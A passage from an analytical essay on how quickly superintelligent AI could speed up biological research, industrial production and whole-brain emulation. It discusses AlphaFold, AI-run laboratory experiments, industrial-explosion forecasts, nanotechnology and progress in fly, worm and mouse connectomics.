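Chollet doesn't claim that individual people have reached that point. He agrees that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of these from computers and other tools.

Other writers reach similar conclusions by looking at the problems that minds work on. According to Smith, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that trained people are already close to the limit in many real-world tasks, because the remaining errors are due to chance. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections. Clifford Sosin argues, much as Kelly does, that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

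If Chollet is right, a superintelligence might not be vastly better than an excellent scientist at choosing the next experiment, in which case it would save fewer rounds of experiments. But he doesn't measure how close people are to the limit, and in mathematics they don't seem to have been very close. Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which human mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, though, so this result is more relevant to Chollet's claim than to Kelly's.

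Smith thinks individual intelligence may well have diminishing returns, but that AI could transform the economy anyway, because people can build more computers and run more copies of an AI faster than they can produce more scientists. AI could also learn the small tricks that skilled workers use but can't explain. He gives the example of Zeiss, a German company whose mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss knows everything about how to make them, because each employee knows a different part. With enough sensors in a factory or laboratory, AI might learn all of it.

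His most interesting suggestion for biology is that nature may follow regularities that are too complicated for anyone to write down as laws but that AI could still learn and use. He calls these "cloud laws" and gives human language as an example. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer talk, without much success, and then AI models learned to do it from huge amounts of text. If ageing or memory works this way, a mind that can hold millions of measurements at once might make progress where no group of people could, though it would still need the measurements.

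### What AI has done in biology so far

Predicting the shapes of proteins is probably the best example of AI replacing experiments. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted many shapes almost as accurately as experiments could. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, far more than any laboratory could have measured in a reasonable time.

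DeepMind trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 protein shapes that biologists had worked out through half a century of experiments. AlphaFold then made it unnecessary to run similar experiments for each new protein. AI has no comparable collection of rejuvenated people or emulated brains to learn from.

A protein's shape is also only a small part of what a drug developer needs to know. Jones uses AlphaFold as an example of an enormous improvement in a narrow set of tasks that doesn't by itself make the whole search for drugs much faster. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) similarly find that AI helps much more at some stages of research than at others. They consider AlphaFold a strong aid to design and think tools for generating research questions have had subtler effects.

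OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, went further and put an AI model in charge of a series of experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how they connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. They tested recipes by making a fluorescent protein that biologists often use for tests. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

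In six rounds over six months, the system tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, about 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports the same saving but gives larger totals, of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.

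Before GPT-5 had seen the rival team's paper, it proposed several ingredients that turned out to be central to that team's success. But the biggest improvement, which came in the fourth round, can't all be credited to GPT-5. By then, Ginkgo's staff had improved both the DNA and the cell extract used in the mixtures, and had given GPT-5 access to the internet, data analysis software and the rival paper. OpenAI acknowledges that people had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients, and that the results cover only one protein and one production system.

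The project took six months. Each mixture needed to incubate for about 20 hours, so if all the mixtures in a round had incubated together, the six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation, about 3% of the total time. GPT-5's thinking probably took up little of the rest, because language models work quickly. Most of it presumably went on preparing and running hundreds of plates, ordering ingredients and fixing problems. More robots and better organisation could shorten all of that, and a superintelligence might well have finished in a few weeks. It could save much less time on an experiment on ageing mice, because most of that time is spent waiting for the mice to age.

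Anthropic's result from September 2026 shows how quickly AI can search existing data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the first results from a biology laboratory that the company set up that spring. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months.

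One of the copies noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for an enzyme was next to a gene for an unknown protein and a row of short, repeated stretches of DNA, rather like those in CRISPR. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims Claude was the first to recognise the larger system around it.

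Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, a Turkish summary of a New York Times report, he says his team had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings, and had regularly used Claude in its research for three of them. He says Claude may have drawn on his team's work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched it. Anthropic replies that it knows of no earlier published description, that it didn't train Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists can't see those inputs.

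Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. But either way, finding the system was probably not the slow part. Human scientists at Anthropic carried out all the experiments, other scientists had not yet reviewed the results, and nobody knew what the system does. If Mestre is right, a specialist team had already spent four years on it. The discovery is roughly where CRISPR was when biologists first noticed its repeats, although the next steps should go much faster with today's tools and a good idea of what to look for.

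### Could simulation do the rest?

Kelly's objection would lose most of its force if simulation could replace most experiments, as Vinge's argument requires. Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in a cell well enough to simulate it in principle, but the amount of calculation required is an obstacle.

A typical human cell contains about 100 trillion atoms. Standard simulations of molecules advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one second of a cell's life takes 500 trillion steps. If each atom needs a thousand calculations per step, a computer that does a billion billion calculations a second would take more than a million years to simulate that second. Faster computers and better mathematics would shorten this time enormously, but a human body has tens of trillions of cells and ages over decades.

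Any useful simulation of a body therefore has to leave out nearly all the detail. For example, it might track a hormone's concentration instead of each of its molecules. Finding out which details are safe to ignore takes experiments. A superintelligence would surely be much better than people at finding such simplifications, and at extracting evidence for them from old data.

Kelly is partly right that someone must test the simulation at the speed of real life, but a laboratory doesn't have to repeat the test for every drug. Once a model of the liver has correctly predicted the effects of hundreds of drugs, researchers can reasonably use it to discard most of the bad candidates for a new drug. They can also test the model against medical records that already cover decades. Amodei hopes more accurate models and simulations will reduce the number of attempts needed in human trials, which seems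 more realistic than hoping they will replace the trials.

Predictions are hardest to check when they go furthest beyond existing data. No medical records describe people aged 150, so a model that predicts good health at that age is extrapolating, even if its predictions for 80-year-olds are accurate. A brain emulation would also be hard to check, because a small error in modelling how neurons change might not show until the emulation had run for months.

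Simulation is much more useful for machines. Engineers can already test many designs for an artificial heart on a computer, because they know the equations for fluid flow and blood follows them fairly well. Predicting whether clots will form in the pump after five years is harder, but the designers can choose materials and shapes they understand. A superintelligence could probably use simulation to skip many rounds of work on a machine body, but far fewer on uploading or ageing, at least in the early years.

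## How fast could AI build the equipment and factories it needs?

The four technologies need microscopes, laboratory robots, computer chips and electricity, which simulation can't produce. Manufacturing time depends mostly on the quantity needed. A good workshop can build one prototype in a few weeks, but treating a hundred million people could require new industries.

Uploading one person falls in between. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that scanning a human brain within a year would take about 16,000 specialised light microscopes, because each would scan only about a fifth of a cubic millimetre of tissue a day. For comparison, *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, describes a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. But the LessWrong essay estimates that the parts for 16,000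 light microscopes would cost only $1 billion to $2 billion, and that building them and preparing the tissue would employ at most about 4,000 people at once, roughly the staff of one large factory. It predicts that the supply of components would cause more trouble than the assembly.

### How long 16,000 microscopes would take

Suppose manufacturers can already make 300 of these microscopes a year, and their output then grows smoothly, doubling every T years. After t years, the total they have made is

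300 × (T / 0.69) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The total reaches 16,000 after these times:

| Output doubles every | Time to make 16,000 |
|---|---|
| Never | 53 years |
| Year | 5.2 years |
| Six months | 3.1 years |
| Two months | 1.3 years |

If production doubles every six months, about half the microscopes are built in the last six months, so starting at 600 a year instead of 300 would save nearly six months. If each microscope started imaging as soon as it was ready, they would complete the year's worth of imaging after about 3.4 years instead of 4.1.

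History gives some idea of which row is realistic. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which a war suddenly increased demand for complicated goods. American tank production in the Second World War grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. Fighter plane production took about eight months to double, and American and European production of artillery shells for Ukraine took about sixteen.

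Doubling output every six months is therefore close to the best that governments at war have managed. Doubling every two months would multiply output 64-fold in a year, and none of these cases comes close. Microscopes would have an advantage over tanks, because it is much easier to keep doubling from a few hundred units than from half a million. A superintelligence could also plan production better than wartime officials did, but it would still have to wait for machine tools to arrive.

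### Converting a factory instead

In March 2020, when hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators, General Motors agreed to help Ventec, a small company near Seattle that had been making roughly 200 a month. GM converted an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, to make them, and the first ventilators shipped in mid-April. By the start of September the two companies had made 30,000, which would have taken Ventec more than twelve years at its old rate.

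GM and Ventec could do this without repeatedly doubling Ventec's output because GM already had a building, a workforce and suppliers able to make hundreds of different parts, and Ventec had a design that already worked on patients.

Something similar could work for microscopes. Denain and Rivière say American manufacturers can completely refit a car assembly plant in 6 to 10 months. If a refit took six months and the factory then made 2,000 microscopes a month, it would have made 16,000 after 14 months, slightly sooner than with two-month doubling. A large car plant makes 20,000 or more vehicles a month, so 2,000 microscopes isn't absurd. But car suppliers don't make precision optics, so a factory that builds cameras or chip-inspection machines would probably be a better choice.

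This only works once there is a finished design to copy. If the first brain scans showed that the microscopes were missing something important, the factory might have to change its tools and start again. Its owners would also have to stop making their existing products. Governments can order that in an emergency, but an AI company would probably have to pay the owners to do it.

### Robots that build robots

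One scan would therefore need only a small part of existing industry. Offering machine bodies or uploads to everyone who wants them would need much more, but some forecasters think AI could expand industry as a whole extremely quickly.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages this might go through. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If that took three years, output would double about every 11 months. Robots would then take over the physical work. With existing technology, the robots and their factories could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Eventually nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things on the scale of molecules, might cut the doubling time to weeks or days.

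The wartime figures offer only limited support for the tenfold rise. American fighter production grew at a rate that would multiply output tenfold in a little over two years. But the aircraft factories grew partly by taking workers and materials from other industries, and an entire economy can't do that. AI would have to get most of the increase by making the same people far more productive.

There is more evidence for robots doubling once a year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Steelmaking needs ore and electricity, for example, and power stations need steel. He assumes that robots and computers replace the workers in each industry and that the economy reinvests everything it makes, then calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. With American production methods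 from 2017, it would double roughly every year.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is of little use without people to staff it. Robots would remove that limit, and they needn't be very cheap. If a $30,000 robot works 24 hours a day in place of someone paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder finds that even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy could double in just over two years.

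Yearly doubling couldn't start on the day superintelligence arrived, because the automated economy would begin with hardly any robots or automated factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the existing economy supplies the initial investment. Suppose the automated sector grows at a rate g, each unit of yearly output needs k units of capital, and investors put a share s of existing output into the sector each year. Total output first doubles after

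ln(1 + gk/s) / g

years. If g is 0.69 (a one-year doubling), k is 3 and s is 10%, that takes about 4.4 years. Raising the investment to 20% of output shortens it only to 3.5. So even on Binder's assumptions, industry as a whole would do little of its explosive growing in the first few years after superintelligence, when enthusiasts expect the first uploads or rejuvenated people.

### Would materials, parts or chips run short?

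Raw materials look like a fairly weak obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1% of economic output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder thinks that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at current costs would make the economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

Shortages of particular parts could be a bigger obstacle. A humanoid robot needs precision gearboxes, called reducers, that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They add that new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

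Denain and Rivière then imagine that useful robots create enormous demand at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million plausible. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of the AI's arrival. The estimates are closer than they look, because Binder counts robots of every kind, while Denain and Rivière count only humanoids and assume that ordinary people run the factories. Still, a calculation that groups thousands of products into 402 industries can easily miss a shortage of one type of gearbox.

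Computer chips could be a similar case. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought that making the most advanced chips might well be the main limit, since the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could build extra chip factories to make up for the delays. Another participant suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce. Neither side had studied chipmaking in enough detail to settle the question.

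The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a different objection, that research productivity is falling sharply, which undercuts forecasts in which research keeps speeding up further research. This doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no new inventions beyond the AI and robots themselves. The calculation also allows for a few jobs that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

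Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables can't be used to predict whether governments would permit one or whether robots will be good enough.

### What robots could do by 2026

Robots were far from replacing factory workers in general. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. But Denain and Rivière say most of these robots couldn't do much useful work, and that people bought them mainly for research and marketing.

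Companies publish videos of robots doing housework, but independent measurements are much rarer. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, research teams wrote software to control a simulated robot in 50 household tasks, such as tidying rooms and preparing food. The winning system scored about 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. This late-2025 result may understate what the best systems could do a year later, but real kitchens are harder for robots than simulated ones.

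Laboratory robots do better because their surroundings are more predictable. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 experiments in eight days, moving between instruments and choosing each new mixture based on earlier results. The robots that tested GPT-5's recipes got through far more mixtures, though with considerable human help. A robot that can repeat one procedure all night is very useful, but a new kind of experiment usually needs a person to set up unfamiliar equipment and work out why it has failed.

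Binder thinks control has held robots back more than hardware has. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic arms. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-pronged hook. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, a superintelligence presumably could too, and it could redesign the work to suit the machine. This is a good reason to expect robots to improve quickly after superintelligence arrives. But somebody would still have to manufacture them, and until then the AI could direct human technicians, as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

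### Building with molecules

The forecasts of doubling in days rest largely on molecular nanotechnology, which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift around until the right ones collide. Drexler wanted machines that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that it bonded only there. Vast numbers of these machines would make small parts, and larger machines would assemble those parts. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated that a desktop factory could make about its own weight in products in an hour. If it could also make all the parts of another factory, the number of factories could in principle double about every hour.

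Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and that there isn't room for all the fingers a machine would need to control them. He also said that atoms would stick to the fingers. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers that pick up atoms one by one. Enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in cells that make proteins) build molecules without fingers. In an exchange of letters published in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would position molecules mechanically and wouldn't need water.

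Smalley's original objection doesn't rule out the machine Drexler had in mind, but Drexler hadn't shown how anyone could build it. A US National Research Council committee reviewed the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems would work.

Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build complicated things, including more ribosomes. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that ribosomes can indirectly make materials other than protein, such as bone, by making the proteins that put its minerals in place. It argues that biology sets only a lower limit on what molecular machines could do, because living things are far from the best that physics allows.

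This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that anyone can build better machines soon. Although a bacterium grows in twenty minutes, living cells need water, a narrow range of temperatures and a steady supply of food. They also make only what their chemistry can handle, which may not include a microscope lens.

By 2026 researchers had built pieces of what Drexler described. IBM scientists arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name in 1989, and in 2003 a Japanese team used a fine tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back. In 2013, chemists led by David Leigh in Manchester made a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order. The machine took about 12 hours to add each one, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds roughly 20 a second. Nobody had publicly demonstrated a general-purpose molecular factory, let alone one that could copy itself.

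A superintelligence might develop nanotechnology much faster than people would. Stiff, dry machine parts should be easier to simulate than living cells, so it could discard most bad designs without building them. But it would have to make its first molecular tools with today's clumsy ones, test them, and then use them to make better tools, and these steps have to happen in order. Nobody knows whether that would take months or decades, so nanotechnology is a poor basis for confidently forecasting uploading within a year or two.

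### Physics and present engineering

Even perfect nanotechnology would need energy to make materials. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder compares the energy that factories use to make materials with the minimum that thermodynamics allows. For most materials, that minimum is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, so even a superintelligent AI could not make smelting ten times more energy-efficient.

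If making each kilogram of material took 20 megajoules, a machine that made its own weight in material every hour would need about 5.6 kilowatts per kilogram of machinery, roughly twice the power of an electric kettle. If a tenth of that became waste heat, each kilogram of machinery would give off several hundred times as much heat as a kilogram of a resting human body. Good cooling could remove that heat from a desktop factory, but a hillside covered in such factories would have trouble getting enough power from the sun.

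Chemistry is seldom the slowest part. Some enzymes carry out a million reactions a second, but ribosomes are much slower because they have to find and place the right amino acid each time. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, so at 20 a second another ribosome needs about six minutes to assemble its protein. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* lists the slow production of ribosomes among the limits on how fast cells divide, but suggests that simpler ribosomes and smaller genomes could speed them up. These limits come from a particular design, which engineers may be able to improve.

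Solar power has even more room for improvement. A modern solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, partly because manufacturers build it to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's *Part 4* describes a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick that would last one year. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about 10 days. Allowing for factories and transport, the energy supply could double every 10 days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on plentiful robot labour to install it.

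With existing production methods and factories running almost constantly, Binder's automated economy doubles in about seven months. Making all its energy free would shorten that only to about five and a half months. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and it is much harder to work out from physics how fast anyone could make them.

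## How close is science to emulating a brain?

In 2026 nobody could have turned a scan of a human brain into a working emulation, even with 16,000 microscopes to make the scan. Nobody had yet done this even for a worm with about 300 neurons.

The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 paper by Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It divides the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running the model on a computer. It also distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

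*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a diary to illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

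### A map, recordings and a model

The roadmap was largely theoretical when it appeared, and the 2025 report reviews what researchers have achieved since. It describes three parts of a brain emulation: a map of the brain's structure, recordings of its activity, and a model that uses both to produce behaviour.

To map the structure of a dead animal's brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them.

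A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the neurons (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). To find these missing details, researchers record living brains, either with electrodes or by engineering neurons to glow when they are active. They adjust a model of the brain until its neurons behave like the recorded ones, then connect it to a simulated body to see whether it acts like the animal.

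Researchers are much further ahead with small animals, and generally further ahead with maps than with recordings.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | Best recording of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system | About half the neurons, for minutes |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second, for two hours |
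| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions, in patients |

The report defines a minimal emulation as a model that includes nearly all the animal's neurons, follows an accurate connectome, represents different cell types, and runs in enough detail to capture when each neuron fires. A model could meet these criteria and still behave nothing like the animal, so the report assesses accuracy separately.

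### The worm that nobody has emulated

In 1986, after 15 years' work, John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. They pieced the map together from five worms.

In 2011, volunteers and scientists started OpenWorm, a project to simulate a whole worm. The simulated worm can crawl, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals passed only from its neurons to its body, so it could not react to its surroundings. Many properties of the worm's cells had never been measured, so the developers had to use figures from other species.

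The most complete worm model in the report is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and feeds sensory signals back to the brain. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its developers checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells, and compared the activity of the whole network with recordings from living worms. The network comparison is weaker evidence because they had already tuned the connections to reproduce realistic activity.

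BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and nearly all of its other behavior. Like all the other worm models in the report, it also omits neuropeptides, chemical signals that can travel between neurons that aren't directly connected. Neuropeptides seem to matter a great deal. When another team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict.

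Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes from the worm that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. That seems right, but the worm doesn't show that emulation is hopeless, as critics sometimes claim. Schons points out that a crawling worm twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow, so researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. The field is also short of researchers, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on emulation. A superintelligence could fix that shortage at once, but it would still have to find a way to record the neurons of a moving worm.

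Larval zebrafish are easier to record because they are transparent. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then sliced and photographed the same fish's brain. The project took hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million. Once the wiring map has been proofread, researchers will have both the wiring and nearly all the activity of one fish's brain, which they need to learn how the two are related. But the recording measured each neuron's activity only about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slowly for the fastest neurons.

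### What fly models get right

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Proofreading the first version took 33 person-years, according to Mineault.

The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the connectome to build a very simple model of the fly brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts by a single figure, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that make a real fly feed. The model also identified neurons involved in grooming, and its activity matched recordings from living flies reasonably well.

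A second model covers part of the fly's visual system. Its developers built it from the connectome and trained it on a visual task. It predicted the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduced the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments, according to Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*. It omits electrical connections between neurons, supporting cells called glia, and chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, as its developers acknowledge in a 2024 article for Machine Learning for Science.

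The success of such crude models is remarkable, and good evidence that wiring reveals much of what a circuit does. But Shiu's model can't learn, fly or court a mate, and his team kept most of its neurons silent so that they wouldn't interfere with feeding. Flies may also be a favourable case, because their brains vary little from fly to fly and, as Mineault notes, wiring determines more of what those brains do, and learning less, than in a mammal's cortex.

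### Did anyone upload a fly in 2026?

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected Shiu's brain model and the visual model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands down to the body, of which a real fly has over 1,000. These readings direct separate controllers, already trained to imitate a walking fly, to move the body forward, turn it or make it groom.

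So the brain model determines what the fly does but doesn't calculate how to move its legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, argues that a short script could have made nearly the same video by having the fly groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Eon Systems concedes much of this. Its staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, what the fly sees barely affects what it does, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

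Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*, a paper describing a virtual fly with a worm's connectome as its brain. After training, this fly also walked. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at Janelia, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might have done as well. A lifelike walk is therefore very weak evidence that a model's brain works like a fly's. Better tests would check whether the model predicts the activity of neurons that weren't used to tune it, and whether removing a neuron changes its behaviour as it would change a real fly's.

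Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, agreed that the result was not "a full blown copy of a fly". In a comment quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but nothing in the fly demonstration makes that date believable.

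In September 2026, researchers formally published a connectome of a male fly with about 166,700 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), says the map took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading. Two days after publication, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra was using the map to steer a virtual fly in the video game Minecraft.

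Other people soon used the connectome to play Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber player, for example, had learned only one song and made little use of its visual input. AI can clearly make the programming very quick, but these programmers started with a map that took a decade to produce and still didn't produce a working simulated fly.

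### Mapping a mouse

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, along with recordings of activity from the same animal. Software had detected the connections, and people had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest comparable map of human tissue, published in 2024, also covers about a cubic millimetre and contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully proofread 104.

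Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, but the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN CONNECTS programme is working towards it. Schons says the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the equipment and methods for a complete map by 2033.

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that the imaging alone would take 20 electron microscopes five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading, in which people check the software's work, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, at least twenty times as much as the imaging, because a single mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more to check. The whole project could last 17 years.

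AI can take over proofreading. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, has learned from thousands of verified examples what real neurons look like, so it can reject most implausible joins by itself. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If it did as well across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

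Two other methods could help. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells and makes the tissue up to twenty times larger, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as different colours and make the neuron easier to trace. Schons thinks all three advances together could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute estimates 10 to 15 years.

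The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the 1986 worm map to about $100 for recent maps of small animals. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, researchers would need to reach roughly $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. If costs keep falling at the past rate, about 165-fold in some 40 years, getting from $100 to one cent would take about another 70 years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a $100 million mouse map would already cost less than $2 per neuron.

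### Why data holds the field back

Missing data is a bigger obstacle than computing power. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. They simulated five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. But nobody had the data to make the model behave like a person. The team had to guess the wiring from a medical scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have.

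A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than enough to simulate the brain of the worm *C. elegans*, and a modern gaming computer can handle a fly's. The report summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) therefore names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Recordings of neural activity are the hardest data to get. A dead brain can be scanned under a microscope for as long as necessary, but activity has to be recorded as it happens. The best methods can follow about a million mouse neurons some 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Following all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. Light doesn't reach far into the brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect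 complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

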